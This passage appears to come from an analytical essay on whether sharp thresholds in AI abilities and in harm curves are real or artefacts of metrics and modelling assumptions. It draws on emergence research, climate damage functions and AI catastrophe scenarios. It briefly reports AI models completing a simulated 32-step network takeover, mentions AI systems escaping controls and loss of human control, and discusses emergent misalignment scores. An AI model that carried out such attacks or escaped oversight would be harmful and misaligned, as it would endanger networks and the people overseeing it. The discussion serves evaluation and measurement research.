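Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test can easily hide this, because a model that answers one question in 500 correctly has an 82 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

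Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent of the abilities on a hand-annotated list appeared under one of two metrics. One gives full marks only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and the other only if the answer matches the target exactly. That percentage needs to be compared with how often researchers use the two metrics, because metrics used on most tasks would account for most of the claims anyway. In a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on several tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

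Finally, they created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got a similar result by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but they can't show that metrics produced the jumps in language models.

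The published version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* makes a weaker claim than the preprint. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds that language models may still have real ones.

Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence arrives, "we should be able to see it coming." The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". The ten-step table supports her objection. A forecaster who knows that success per step will reach 0.99 still has to know how long the dangerous task is, because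 the chance of success is 90 per cent with ten steps but 37 per cent with 100.

### Abilities that start from nothing

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the main reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models on the same body of text and gave them 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the training text) rather than by size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

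On eight of the question sets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. This pattern is a kink rather than a jump, but it is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a steep climb is, because no increasing rescaling can make the flat part slope.

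A coarse metric could still hide small improvements, so Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that models assigned to the right answer stayed at chance level until the loss reached the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but not past the level of uniform guessing. With four options, assigning 25 per cent to each gives a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better, while assigning 100 per cent to a random option gives an average of 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading probability evenly, without getting better at identifying the right answer. So a smoothly improving Brier score, such as LaMDA's, doesn't prove that a model was gradually acquiring the ability.

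Du and colleagues point out that the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 isn't universal, and values for models with different training data aren't directly comparable. They also say there is no guarantee of further tipping points at larger scales.

Later work mostly supports the idea that some transitions are real. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes abilities that appeared at roughly the same loss in models of different sizes, although the smallest model was an exception for one ability. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. All-or-nothing grading can't explain that result, but the result comes from small models and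 has no direct bearing on dangerous skills.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. The score divides the range of performance by the median step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size get 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the score is 8.5. That was too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 a leap.

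### A real event that a smoother scale leaves out

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case they studied, the argument would still need its second premise, that whatever disappears under a change of measure is not a feature of the world. By that premise, a gentle rise would also be an artefact, because the formula for *g* turns a straight line into a near-step. We could still rank outcomes, but we couldn't say how much worse one was than another. A critic who treats the smooth curve as the true one needs a separate reason for preferring it.

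Changing the metric is still a useful test if the transition persists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists it among four checks that strengthen a claim of emergence, along with changing the prompt, using a different slice of the data and examining the mechanism. But if the transition disappears, something may still have happened, because the new metric may leave out the event that matters.

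The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, built a 32-step network attack that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's next model in the test, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

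The change is a moderate improvement when measured by the average number of steps, but counting completed attacks shows that a model has done something no earlier one could. Both descriptions are true of the same runs, and the three takeovers happened whichever measure is used.

Which measure is better depends on the harm. A criminal who wants to lock a company out of its entire network gains little from an attack that stalls at step 22, so completion is close to the right measure. A spy looking for one set of files may find them halfway through, so each additional step has some chance of doing damage and a smoother measure would be better.

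Ten attempts are too few to show how abruptly the chance of completion changed. On the rough assumption that every step has the same chance of success and that an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6 per cent. The chance of completing the attack would be about 22 per cent in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. A model with a 22 per cent chance would fail all ten attempts about 9 per cent of the time. The older model may therefore have been closer to finishing than its record suggests, much as the smallest GPT-3 models were better at arithmetic than short tests showed.

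Within weeks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported six completions in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI thought it was too early to say whether these models marked a new, faster trend.

A model that completes a simulated attack might not be able to cause the same harm in a real one, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). It mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against a sudden jump in actual damage, but weak evidence about expected harm, since a rare disaster can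 become much more likely without happening in the first few months.

### A leaping benchmark and a steady index

Two measures of AI progress in 2026 follow very different curves. The first, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the leading models all scored below 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

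The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also from September, gives the same model a score of 167. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so GPT-6 Astra is only slightly ahead of Epoch's long-run trend of about 14 points a year.

It is natural to suspect that ARC-AGI-3's scoring creates the jump. For each level an AI completes, the testers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then square the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, not 50, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The designers chose the square because a linear score would give too much credit to inefficient play.

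But the squaring explains little of the jump. If an AI were equally efficient on every level, scores of 1 and 63 per cent would correspond to efficiencies of 10 and 79 per cent, so without the squaring the rise in percentage points would be slightly larger. The early scores were low mainly because models failed to complete levels at all. In a game with five levels, an AI that finished only the introductory level, at human efficiency, would score 6.7 per cent.

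The test conditions matter more than the choice of scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. With similar features, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Under the standard conditions, its score fell to 17.5 per cent when ARC Prize set it to use little reasoning. Differences this large between runs of one model make it hard to interpret a jump between models as a jump in a single underlying ability.

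Another ARC Prize finding suggests a real transition. Its researchers expected AI systems to solve the games but to need far more exploration than people do. They found instead that once a leading model "understands" a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. If models tend to go straight from failing a level to solving it efficiently, almost any reasonable scoring rule will show large gains when a new model understands many more levels.

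It would be a mistake to treat the smoother index as the neutral one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit more than 1,300 actual scores. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing every *α* by it. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero and the unit by convention. For the published index, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes.

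The choice goes deeper than the zero and the unit. Replace *C* with *X* = exp(*C*) and *D* with *Y* = exp(*D*), and the formula becomes

*X*^*α* / (*X*^*α* + *Y*^*α*).

Replacing a model's capability score with its exponential leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, so no data could favour one scale over the other. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rises linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. On the new scale, the same progress is exponential growth of about 73 per cent a year. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues point out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in strength.

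Ho and colleagues offer a third scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Their fitted formula converts a capability score *C* into a time horizon of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the original scale, so by this formula its time horizon is about 48 times as long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between the index and time horizons. Epoch can combine many benchmarks because the index isn't tied to anything outside them, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

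The steady rise is still a real finding, since the fitting procedure uses no information about dates. But the index measures general capability averaged over many benchmarks, so a leap in one skill barely moves it. If a harm depends on that skill, a modeller who uses the index as the underlying variable could miss the leap.

### Settling what the scale is for

Fogelson and colleagues argue that policymakers must decide which metric suits each domain before drawing conclusions from it. They imagine two software engineers who use AI coding agents. The first checks the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work. The second wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. In the ten-step table, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 per step raises the first engineer's success rate by nine percentage points, leaving almost nothing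 more to gain. The second engineer gets an agent that can handle tasks ten times as long. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute over emergence depends partly on what a metric means for actual mastery of a task.

The right measure of harm may not be one that any benchmark reports. Fogelson and colleagues consider a test that records how often an AI system misbehaves. If more capable systems do more damage each time, expected harm is that frequency multiplied by a growing amount of damage per incident. If the frequency halves every year while the damage per incident triples, then after ten years misbehaviour is about a thousand times rarer on the test, but expected harm has grown 58-fold.

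Unlike a ranking of AI models, a harm measure is also used to calculate expected harm, which is an average, and averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between values are meaningful. In the earlier example, the steady plan led to a certain harm of 4.5, while the risky plan usually led to 2 but sometimes to 6. The risky plan was better on the plain scale. On the rescaled measure *g*, expected harm is about 0.07 for the steady plan and 1.0 for the risky one, so the steady plan is better, even though the two scales rank every certain outcome identically. Changing the scale therefore changes how much risk people should accept to avoid the worst outcomes, and an analyst who does this needs to defend the change as a judgement about value.

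Schaeffer and colleagues recognise the equivalent problem for AI abilities. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies that measure whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

Agreeing on what to count removes much of the freedom to rescale. Suppose people agree to measure harm in deaths and to count every death equally. They can still choose a baseline and a unit, such as single deaths or thousands, but neither choice can turn a straight line into a near-step. If deaths then rise steeply with the height of a river or the capability of an AI system, the steepness comes from the levee or the attack rather than from how harm is measured. Someone who thinks the last deaths before extinction count for more will draw a steeper curve from the same facts, but they disagree with those who count every death equally about value.

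## The objection that the threshold is put in by hand

A modeller who measures harm in deaths or lost income still has to specify how much of either would follow from a given amount of warming or level of AI capability. Often nobody has observed the part of this relationship that matters most. If the modeller fills it in with a function that rises steeply at some point, the results will show harm rising steeply there. Those results are not evidence that real harm behaves this way, because the model would have produced them whatever the world was like.

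This charge of circularity is separate from the objection about scale, since it applies even to a model that counts every death equally. Climate economics is a clear example, because economists have to estimate the monetary damage from temperatures that no human society has experienced.

### Two curves that agree at two degrees

To weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of warming, economists use a damage function, which gives the loss at each rise in global average temperature. William Nordhaus's DICE model, one of the best-known models linking the climate to the economy, uses a quadratic one. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, writes the version from 2008 as

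*C* = 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)²),

where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *C* is the share of consumption that remains. Weitzman treats every loss from climate change, of whatever kind, as if it were lost consumption. He then adds a term to the denominator:

*C* = 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754).

The table gives the loss, 1 − *C*, under each formula.

| Warming | Loss without the added term | Loss with the added term |
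|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At two degrees the added term is only about 0.0005, because raising a fraction to a high power makes it tiny. Above 6.081 degrees the term is greater than one and grows very quickly. Weitzman likens the effect to a tipping point at around six degrees. The curve has no jump, though, and the loss rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a fairly wide range, from about 4.1 to 8.4 degrees.

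Weitzman derived the figures 6.081 and 6.754, which look like measurements, from two points he had chosen himself: a loss of 50 per cent at six degrees and 99 per cent at twelve. At six degrees, half of consumption remains, so the denominator must be 2. The quadratic term supplies 0.086, so the added term must supply 0.914. At twelve degrees, the denominator must be 100, so the added term must supply about 98.7. Doubling the temperature therefore multiplies the added term by about 108, which requires an exponent of about 6.75, since 2^6.75 is about 108.

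Weitzman gives reasons for his two points. He cites a study of heat stress which estimated that, with 11 or 12 degrees of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat and humidity would kill a person after about six hours' exposure. This threshold is a real physical one, because a body can shed heat only so fast. He describes six degrees as about as much warming as people can imagine, and mentions a survey of 52 experts whose answers implied that about three of five major climate tipping points would have been triggered by then. But neither the study nor the survey estimates a loss of consumption. Weitzman calls the two temperatures "iconic" and arbitrary, and invites readers who disagree with his losses to substitute their own.

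A more optimistic guess about the loss at twelve degrees can produce a much more pessimistic estimate for four degrees, a temperature policymakers are more likely to ask about. Suppose someone thinks that twelve degrees would destroy 90 per cent of consumption instead of 99, and keeps the 50 per cent loss at six degrees. The exponent falls to about 3.2, and the loss at four degrees rises from 9 to 22 per cent. Both curves pass through the same point at six degrees, so the one that climbs more gently has to be higher at lower temperatures.

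The added term also changes the case for cutting emissions. If greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the middle of Weitzman's three probability distributions gives a 19 per cent chance of at least six degrees of warming, and so of losing at least half of consumption. Without the term, a loss that large would take 20.46 degrees. Weitzman puts the chance of that much warming at about 0.1 per cent, but his distribution implies about 0.003 per cent.

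Weitzman's measure of welfare magnifies the difference between the two formulas because it weights each outcome by one over the square of the consumption that remains. If no warming has a weight of 1, twelve degrees of warming has a weight of 1.8 under the older formula and about 10,000 under the new one. An outcome with a chance of less than 1 per cent can then dominate the calculation. Weitzman concludes that, in his examples, the main reason to limit greenhouse gases is to insure against catastrophic warming, but that conclusion depends on the part of the curve that he filled in by hand.

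He calls the model a toy, admits that the damage function is artificial, and says his purpose is to show how strongly such models can depend on their assumptions. The charge of circularity doesn't undermine that purpose, because you show that a result depends on an assumption by changing the assumption. The charge would be fair against someone who cited the 50 per cent loss as a finding about the climate.

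### Leaving the term out is also a choice

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argues that most of the damage functions in these models are "completely made up", with no basis in theory or data. Modellers usually choose numbers that give losses of 1 or 2 per cent at two degrees of warming and 2 to 4 per cent at three or four degrees, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had put losses at 1 to 5 per cent of GDP for four degrees. Pindyck calls this "a bit circular", because the IPCC had taken its figure from a survey of several such models.

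This criticism applies to gentle curves as well as steep ones. Pindyck's two examples are Nordhaus's function and an earlier one of Weitzman's, exp(−*βT*²), where *β* is a constant. If *β* is set to match Nordhaus's function at low temperatures, Weitzman's gives a loss of 29 per cent at twelve degrees and Nordhaus's gives 26 per cent, so both curves are gentle. Pindyck thinks it is meaningless to put five or seven degrees into either of them.

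He also doubts that damage functions describe the right kind of loss. In most of them, warming lowers the level of GDP in a given year, but he cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced GDP growth. Slower growth can add up to an enormous loss without a threshold or a sudden jump in any year. If an economy grows at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2, it will be about 39 per cent smaller after a century than it would have been.

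Weitzman agrees that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme temperatures, but he argues that a modeller who leaves out the extra term is still assuming that extreme warming does little damage. Nordhaus's curve has the same general shape as Weitzman's, a slow start followed by a climb towards total loss. It reaches half of that loss at 20.46 degrees of warming instead of six, and nobody has measured either point. At 18 degrees, which Weitzman compares to a global "death temperature", Nordhaus's formula still leaves 56 per cent of consumption. Weitzman says the formula is "pre-ordained" to make extreme climate change look negligible, whatever else the modeller assumes. In fairness to Nordhaus, he adds that economists calibrated such functions for small amounts of warming and that Nordhaus himself did not project beyond six degrees.

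The DICE manual says that leaving thresholds out is consistent with a survey of climate tipping points led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton. Nordhaus read the survey as finding no critical tipping point with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reaches at least three degrees. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) disputes his use of the survey, and points out that it also warned of at least five other parts of the climate system that could surprise us with a nearby tipping point. Even on Nordhaus's reading, the survey would justify a smooth curve only up to three degrees. But the formula has no such limit, and the manual's reason doesn't cover the range where Weitzman's curve turns upwards.

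A defender of the older function could argue that it is simpler, since it has one number to choose and Weitzman's has three. That is a good reason to prefer it for small amounts of warming, where the two functions give nearly the same results. At two degrees they differ by only about 0.05 percentage points, far less than anyone could detect in economic data. For the same reason, a good fit at two degrees is almost no evidence about which function is right at six. Extending the simpler curve that far is also a guess, though a less noticeable one because it adds no term to the formula.

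So the circularity objection applies to models that assume a smooth curve as well as to those that assume a steep climb. Neither can show whether there is a steep climb, because the answer is already built into their assumptions.

Pindyck proposes dropping the elaborate models when thinking about catastrophe. He would ask what disasters a range of economists and climate scientists would accept as plausible, measured by the share of the world's productive capital they would destroy, and how likely each one is. He compares this to the Cold War, when analysts had no data from which to estimate the risk of nuclear war but still had to judge what arms control was worth. These numbers would be as subjective as Weitzman's 50 per cent, but nobody could mistake them for the output of a scientific model. Pindyck does not think ignorance is a reason to wait, since he regards cutting emissions as insurance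 against an unlikely catastrophe.

### Later attempts to find the shape

Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, tried to settle the question by collecting 36 usable estimates of global damage from 27 studies and treating them as data points on an unknown curve. Their preferred fit gives a loss of 1.63 per cent of income at three degrees and 6.53 per cent at six. They then raise these figures by 25 per cent to cover damage that the studies left out, an adjustment they describe as a judgement. They ran several tests for thresholds and found no sign of a sharp discontinuity or a strong upward bend.

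This is some evidence against a steep climb, but its value depends on how the 27 studies reached their figures. The data points are researchers' estimates, often made with models of the kind Pindyck criticises, not observations of warmer worlds. If those researchers assumed that damage rises smoothly, or left out tipping points, a search of their results would find no threshold even if one existed. The estimates also aren't independent. Nordhaus and Moffat note that two studies may rely on the same earlier work, or that one may update another. The fitted curve also assumes that damage grows with the square of the temperature, so its loss at six degrees has to be four times its loss at three.

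The evidence is also thin. Nordhaus and Moffat searched a database of economics papers and got nearly 1,700 results, but only 24 seemed to address global damage and 11 gave enough information to calculate it. They present their survey as a small first step and quote a US National Academies panel that wanted future models to include damage from "critical climatic or socioeconomic thresholds".

Another meta-analysis, *Few and not so far between*, finds strong evidence that earlier surveys made the curve too flat by counting some estimates twice and leaving out relevant variables. The size of this error depends greatly on how the analyst treats speculative estimates for more than four degrees of warming. The data are therefore weakest in the range where a threshold like Weitzman's would appear.

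Some modellers now treat the shape of the damage function as another unknown. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* cites Pindyck on the difficulty of knowing which damage function is correct, and runs its model with functions of different shapes and, within each shape, different levels of damage. Even with pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, one version of the model supports keeping warming below two degrees by 2100, provided the discount rate is 2 per cent or lower.

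Averaging over shapes is more honest than choosing one, but someone still has to choose the shapes and their weights, and a steep curve can decide the result even if the analyst considers it unlikely. Suppose an analyst gives Nordhaus's function a weight of 90 per cent and Weitzman's 10 per cent. The expected loss at six degrees is then about 12 per cent, not far above the 8 per cent that Nordhaus's function gives alone. But if the analyst also uses Weitzman's measure of welfare, twelve degrees of warming counts as about 1,000, more than 500 times as much as under Nordhaus's function alone.

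### Accumulating harm from AI

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are based on even less data. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the usual picture of such a catastrophe as "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent system arrives and causes extinction or permanent collapse in one abrupt event. The paper contrasts this with the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

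Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into essential networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem seems survivable by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, weakened financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

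A graph in the paper plots the severity of disruption against time for both hypotheses. The accumulative line zigzags upwards, with dips for partial recoveries, and a "critical threshold" is marked. Kasirzadeh gives no reason for putting the threshold at one level rather than another, and says in a footnote that evaluating it is beyond the scope of the paper. The graph is therefore easy to misread as a claim that accumulated harm becomes catastrophic at a particular level. In the same footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests that others might set a value by combining risk assessments, historical precedents and expert opinion, and updating the result as conditions change.

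Dismissing the paper because of this graph would be unfair. Kasirzadeh says the graph shows qualitative differences and makes no specific predictions about timing or severity. Kasirzadeh makes a causal argument that different AI systems can damage different parts of society, that these kinds of damage make each other worse, and that a society weakened in this way may not survive a shock it could once have absorbed. Readers can accept or reject each claim without knowing where the threshold is.

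They can even accept all of them and still deny that there is a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 10 units of resilience, that each disruption removes one, and that a shock causes collapse if it is larger than the resilience that remains. If every shock has a size of 3.5, the society can survive a shock after six disruptions but not after seven. Now suppose instead that shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The chance that a given shock causes collapse is 0.7 per cent at the start, 5 per cent after four disruptions, 14 per cent after six and 37 per cent after eight. Each disruption multiplies that chance by about 1.65, and there is no point at which the society switches from safe to unsafe. Kasirzadeh's story of accumulation followed by a trigger fits both versions.

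As with the two models of the levee, looking for a safe limit makes sense under the first version, while preventing any disruption helps under the second. Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring critical thresholds and looking for early warning signs, which assumes something closer to the first version. But Kasirzadeh also says researchers still need to model these feedbacks and test the models against historical data and experiments.

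Historical support for the hypothesis is limited so far. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing its ability to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, giving the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence for a point of no return, because the world's economies and institutions survived a severe shock.

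### A score without a calibrated threshold

In a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki are more explicit about what a curve can't show. They identify several ways AI could contribute to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control, and ask what would have to go wrong at each stage. They stress that evidence for one stage doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, demonstrating that an AI system can escape its controls wouldn't show that the resulting damage would spread or that people couldn't recover from it.

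They warn that their uncalibrated S-shaped score does not establish an empirical threshold or a probability of catastrophe. The earlier example with invented weights shows why this warning is needed. An AI system with a capability of 5 and the weakest possible safeguards had a weighted sum of zero, and so a score of 0.5. Changing the constant in the sum from −10 to −5 raises the same system's score to 0.993, and changing it to −15 lowers the score to 0.007. Nobody has an observation that would favour one of these constants over the others.

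Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same caution to the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, but it hasn't necessarily passed a danger point, because safeguards may still have a margin to spare. A gap that isn't growing may also already be too large. They conclude that no benchmark or uncalibrated score can establish that an existential threshold has been crossed.

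They calculate probabilities separately from the score. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* the probability that, if one happens, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then

*p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*,

where *r* is the probability of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe of that kind, for example through a gradual loss of control. If *p* is 2 per cent, *Q* is 90 per cent and *r* is 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.7 per cent. The formula is true by the rules of probability, so it can't be wrong about AI. But for the same reason it can't supply any of the three numbers.

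### What follows from an assumed threshold

Assuming a threshold can still show what would happen if it were real. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game showed how people respond to a known threshold, and that evidence would be just as good if the climate had none. Perrier's advice to stay away from critical values, however, makes sense only if such values exist. Trying several assumed locations shows whether a decision depends on where the threshold is, as the choice between the steady and the risky plan did.

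An assumed threshold can also be used to calculate how likely a real one must be before it should change a decision. Suppose that six degrees of warming is otherwise certain, and that preventing it would cost 15 per cent of consumption. The warming itself would cost 8 per cent on Nordhaus's curve and 50 per cent on Weitzman's, so prevention is worth paying for only on Weitzman's. Someone who cares only about average consumption should pay if they think Weitzman's curve has more than about a 17 per cent chance of being right, and someone averse to large losses should pay at a lower probability.

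The two formulas produce the figure of 17 per cent, but they provide no evidence about whether the actual probability is higher or lower. That evidence has to come from outside the damage function, for instance from research on crops, heat stress or ice sheets. Running the model at higher precision wouldn't provide it, and neither would ten more models with the same term if their builders all copied it from Weitzman. A threshold is better supported when it follows from an independently tested account of how a system behaves, because the evidence for that account is also evidence for the threshold.

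## How to tell a real threshold from an artificial one

A formula that contains a threshold isn't evidence that the threshold is real, but a few checks can show where a sharp transition comes from. The modeller can remove the threshold function, move it, or measure the outcomes on another scale using only the model and existing results. Comparing fitted curves and looking for signs of tipping require observations.

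### Remove the threshold function

The easiest check is to delete the threshold function and run the model again. If the sharp transition disappears, the function created it, at least within the model. Weitzman's damage curve fails this test, because removing the added term reduces the loss at six degrees of warming from 50 per cent to 8 per cent. If the transition remains, it comes from something else, as it does in the lake, where the amount of algae itself changes abruptly.

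Part of a transition can also remain. In the earlier example with one S-curve in the world and another in the measure, removing the measure's S-curve leaves a transition that is still sharp but much less steep.

Deleting a penalty removes both the sudden jump and the harm it added, so it can be unclear which of the two changed the result. With a penalty of 100 points at *x* = 5, the steady plan was better than the risky one, but under the plain measure the risky plan was better. To separate the two effects, the modeller can keep the 100 points and spread them evenly over the scale from 0 to 10, which makes harm equal to 11*x*. The steady plan then scores 49.5 and the risky plan 26.4, so the risky plan is still better. The case for the steady plan therefore depends on the sudden jump.

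Neither result proves whether the threshold is real. A transition that survives may still come from an earlier assumption, as the lake's jump comes from the tipping equation. One that disappears may have represented something the model leaves out, such as the future lives missing from a count of deaths.

The same check works on published findings that depend on a cut-off. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents in 16 languages. The agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive, and Fukui varied how many of them had instructions to refuse harm and protect vulnerable people. A "collective pathology" index rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective speech. Giving the instructions to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index in eight languages and raised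 it in the other eight, and Fukui reports that the two groups separate completely.

Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether the change was above or below zero, so the groups were bound to differ. The changes range from −2.49 for English to +1.87 for Dutch. The gap around zero, between Portuguese at −0.32 and Korean at +0.15, is about as wide as the gap between Japanese and French and half as wide as the one between Turkish and Swedish. A preregistered test found that the two groups respond differently to the instructions, which suggests that the differences between languages are real, but splitting a continuous range of languages in two could produce the same result.

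### Move the location and the steepness

If moving the threshold within its reasonable range changes the conclusion, the modeller needs evidence for one location over the others. Otherwise, the modeller doesn't need to know exactly where it is.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, ran this kind of check on a method that teaches language models to give similar answers to related prompts. They started with models that showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, had made them misbehave more broadly. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani kept the same scores, moved the cut-off, and compared 75 runs of consistency training with the starting models.

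| Cut-off | Runs in which misalignment fell | Mean change in misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 percentage points |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the cut-off, since misalignment fell in at least 72 of the 75 runs at every cut-off tried. But the size of the effect varies by more than a factor of four. Someone could safely report that the training reduced misalignment in these runs, but anyone who reports a reduction of 4.3 points should also state the cut-off used.

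The rows for 25 and 30 are identical, as are those for 35 and 40, so the five cut-offs amount to only three distinct tests. The rows would match if the judge gave almost all its scores in multiples of ten, because moving the cut-off from 25 to 30 would then reclassify almost nothing.

Africa and Mani infer from the growing effect that the training mainly removes borderline answers, those scoring between 20 and 40, and leaves the worst ones relatively intact. The changes in the table don't establish this, because removing the same share of bad answers at every level could produce nearly the same changes. If 3 per cent of answers had scored below 20 and 13 per cent below 40, halving both rates would lower them by 1.5 and 6.5 points.

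Moving one cut-off also doesn't test the other choices in a study. In the main results for emergent misalignment, which cover 160 runs, only 72 per cent showed a reduction. The choice of runs therefore affected that percentage much more than the choice of cut-off did.

Changing the cut-off can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose training raises the share of answers scoring below 20 from 2 to 4 per cent, but lowers the share scoring below 40 from 20 to 10 per cent. Measured misalignment doubles with a cut-off of 20 and halves with a cut-off of 40. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on how much worse answers below 20 are than those between 20 and 40.

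If the rate of scores below the cut-off falls at every possible cut-off, average harm falls under any measure that assigns more harm to lower scores. Any such measure is a sum of steps of different heights at different cut-offs, so average harm is the sum of the rates at those cut-offs, weighted by the heights. An S-curve is a sum of many small steps, so a researcher who has tried a sharp cut-off at every location doesn't need to test gradual ones too.

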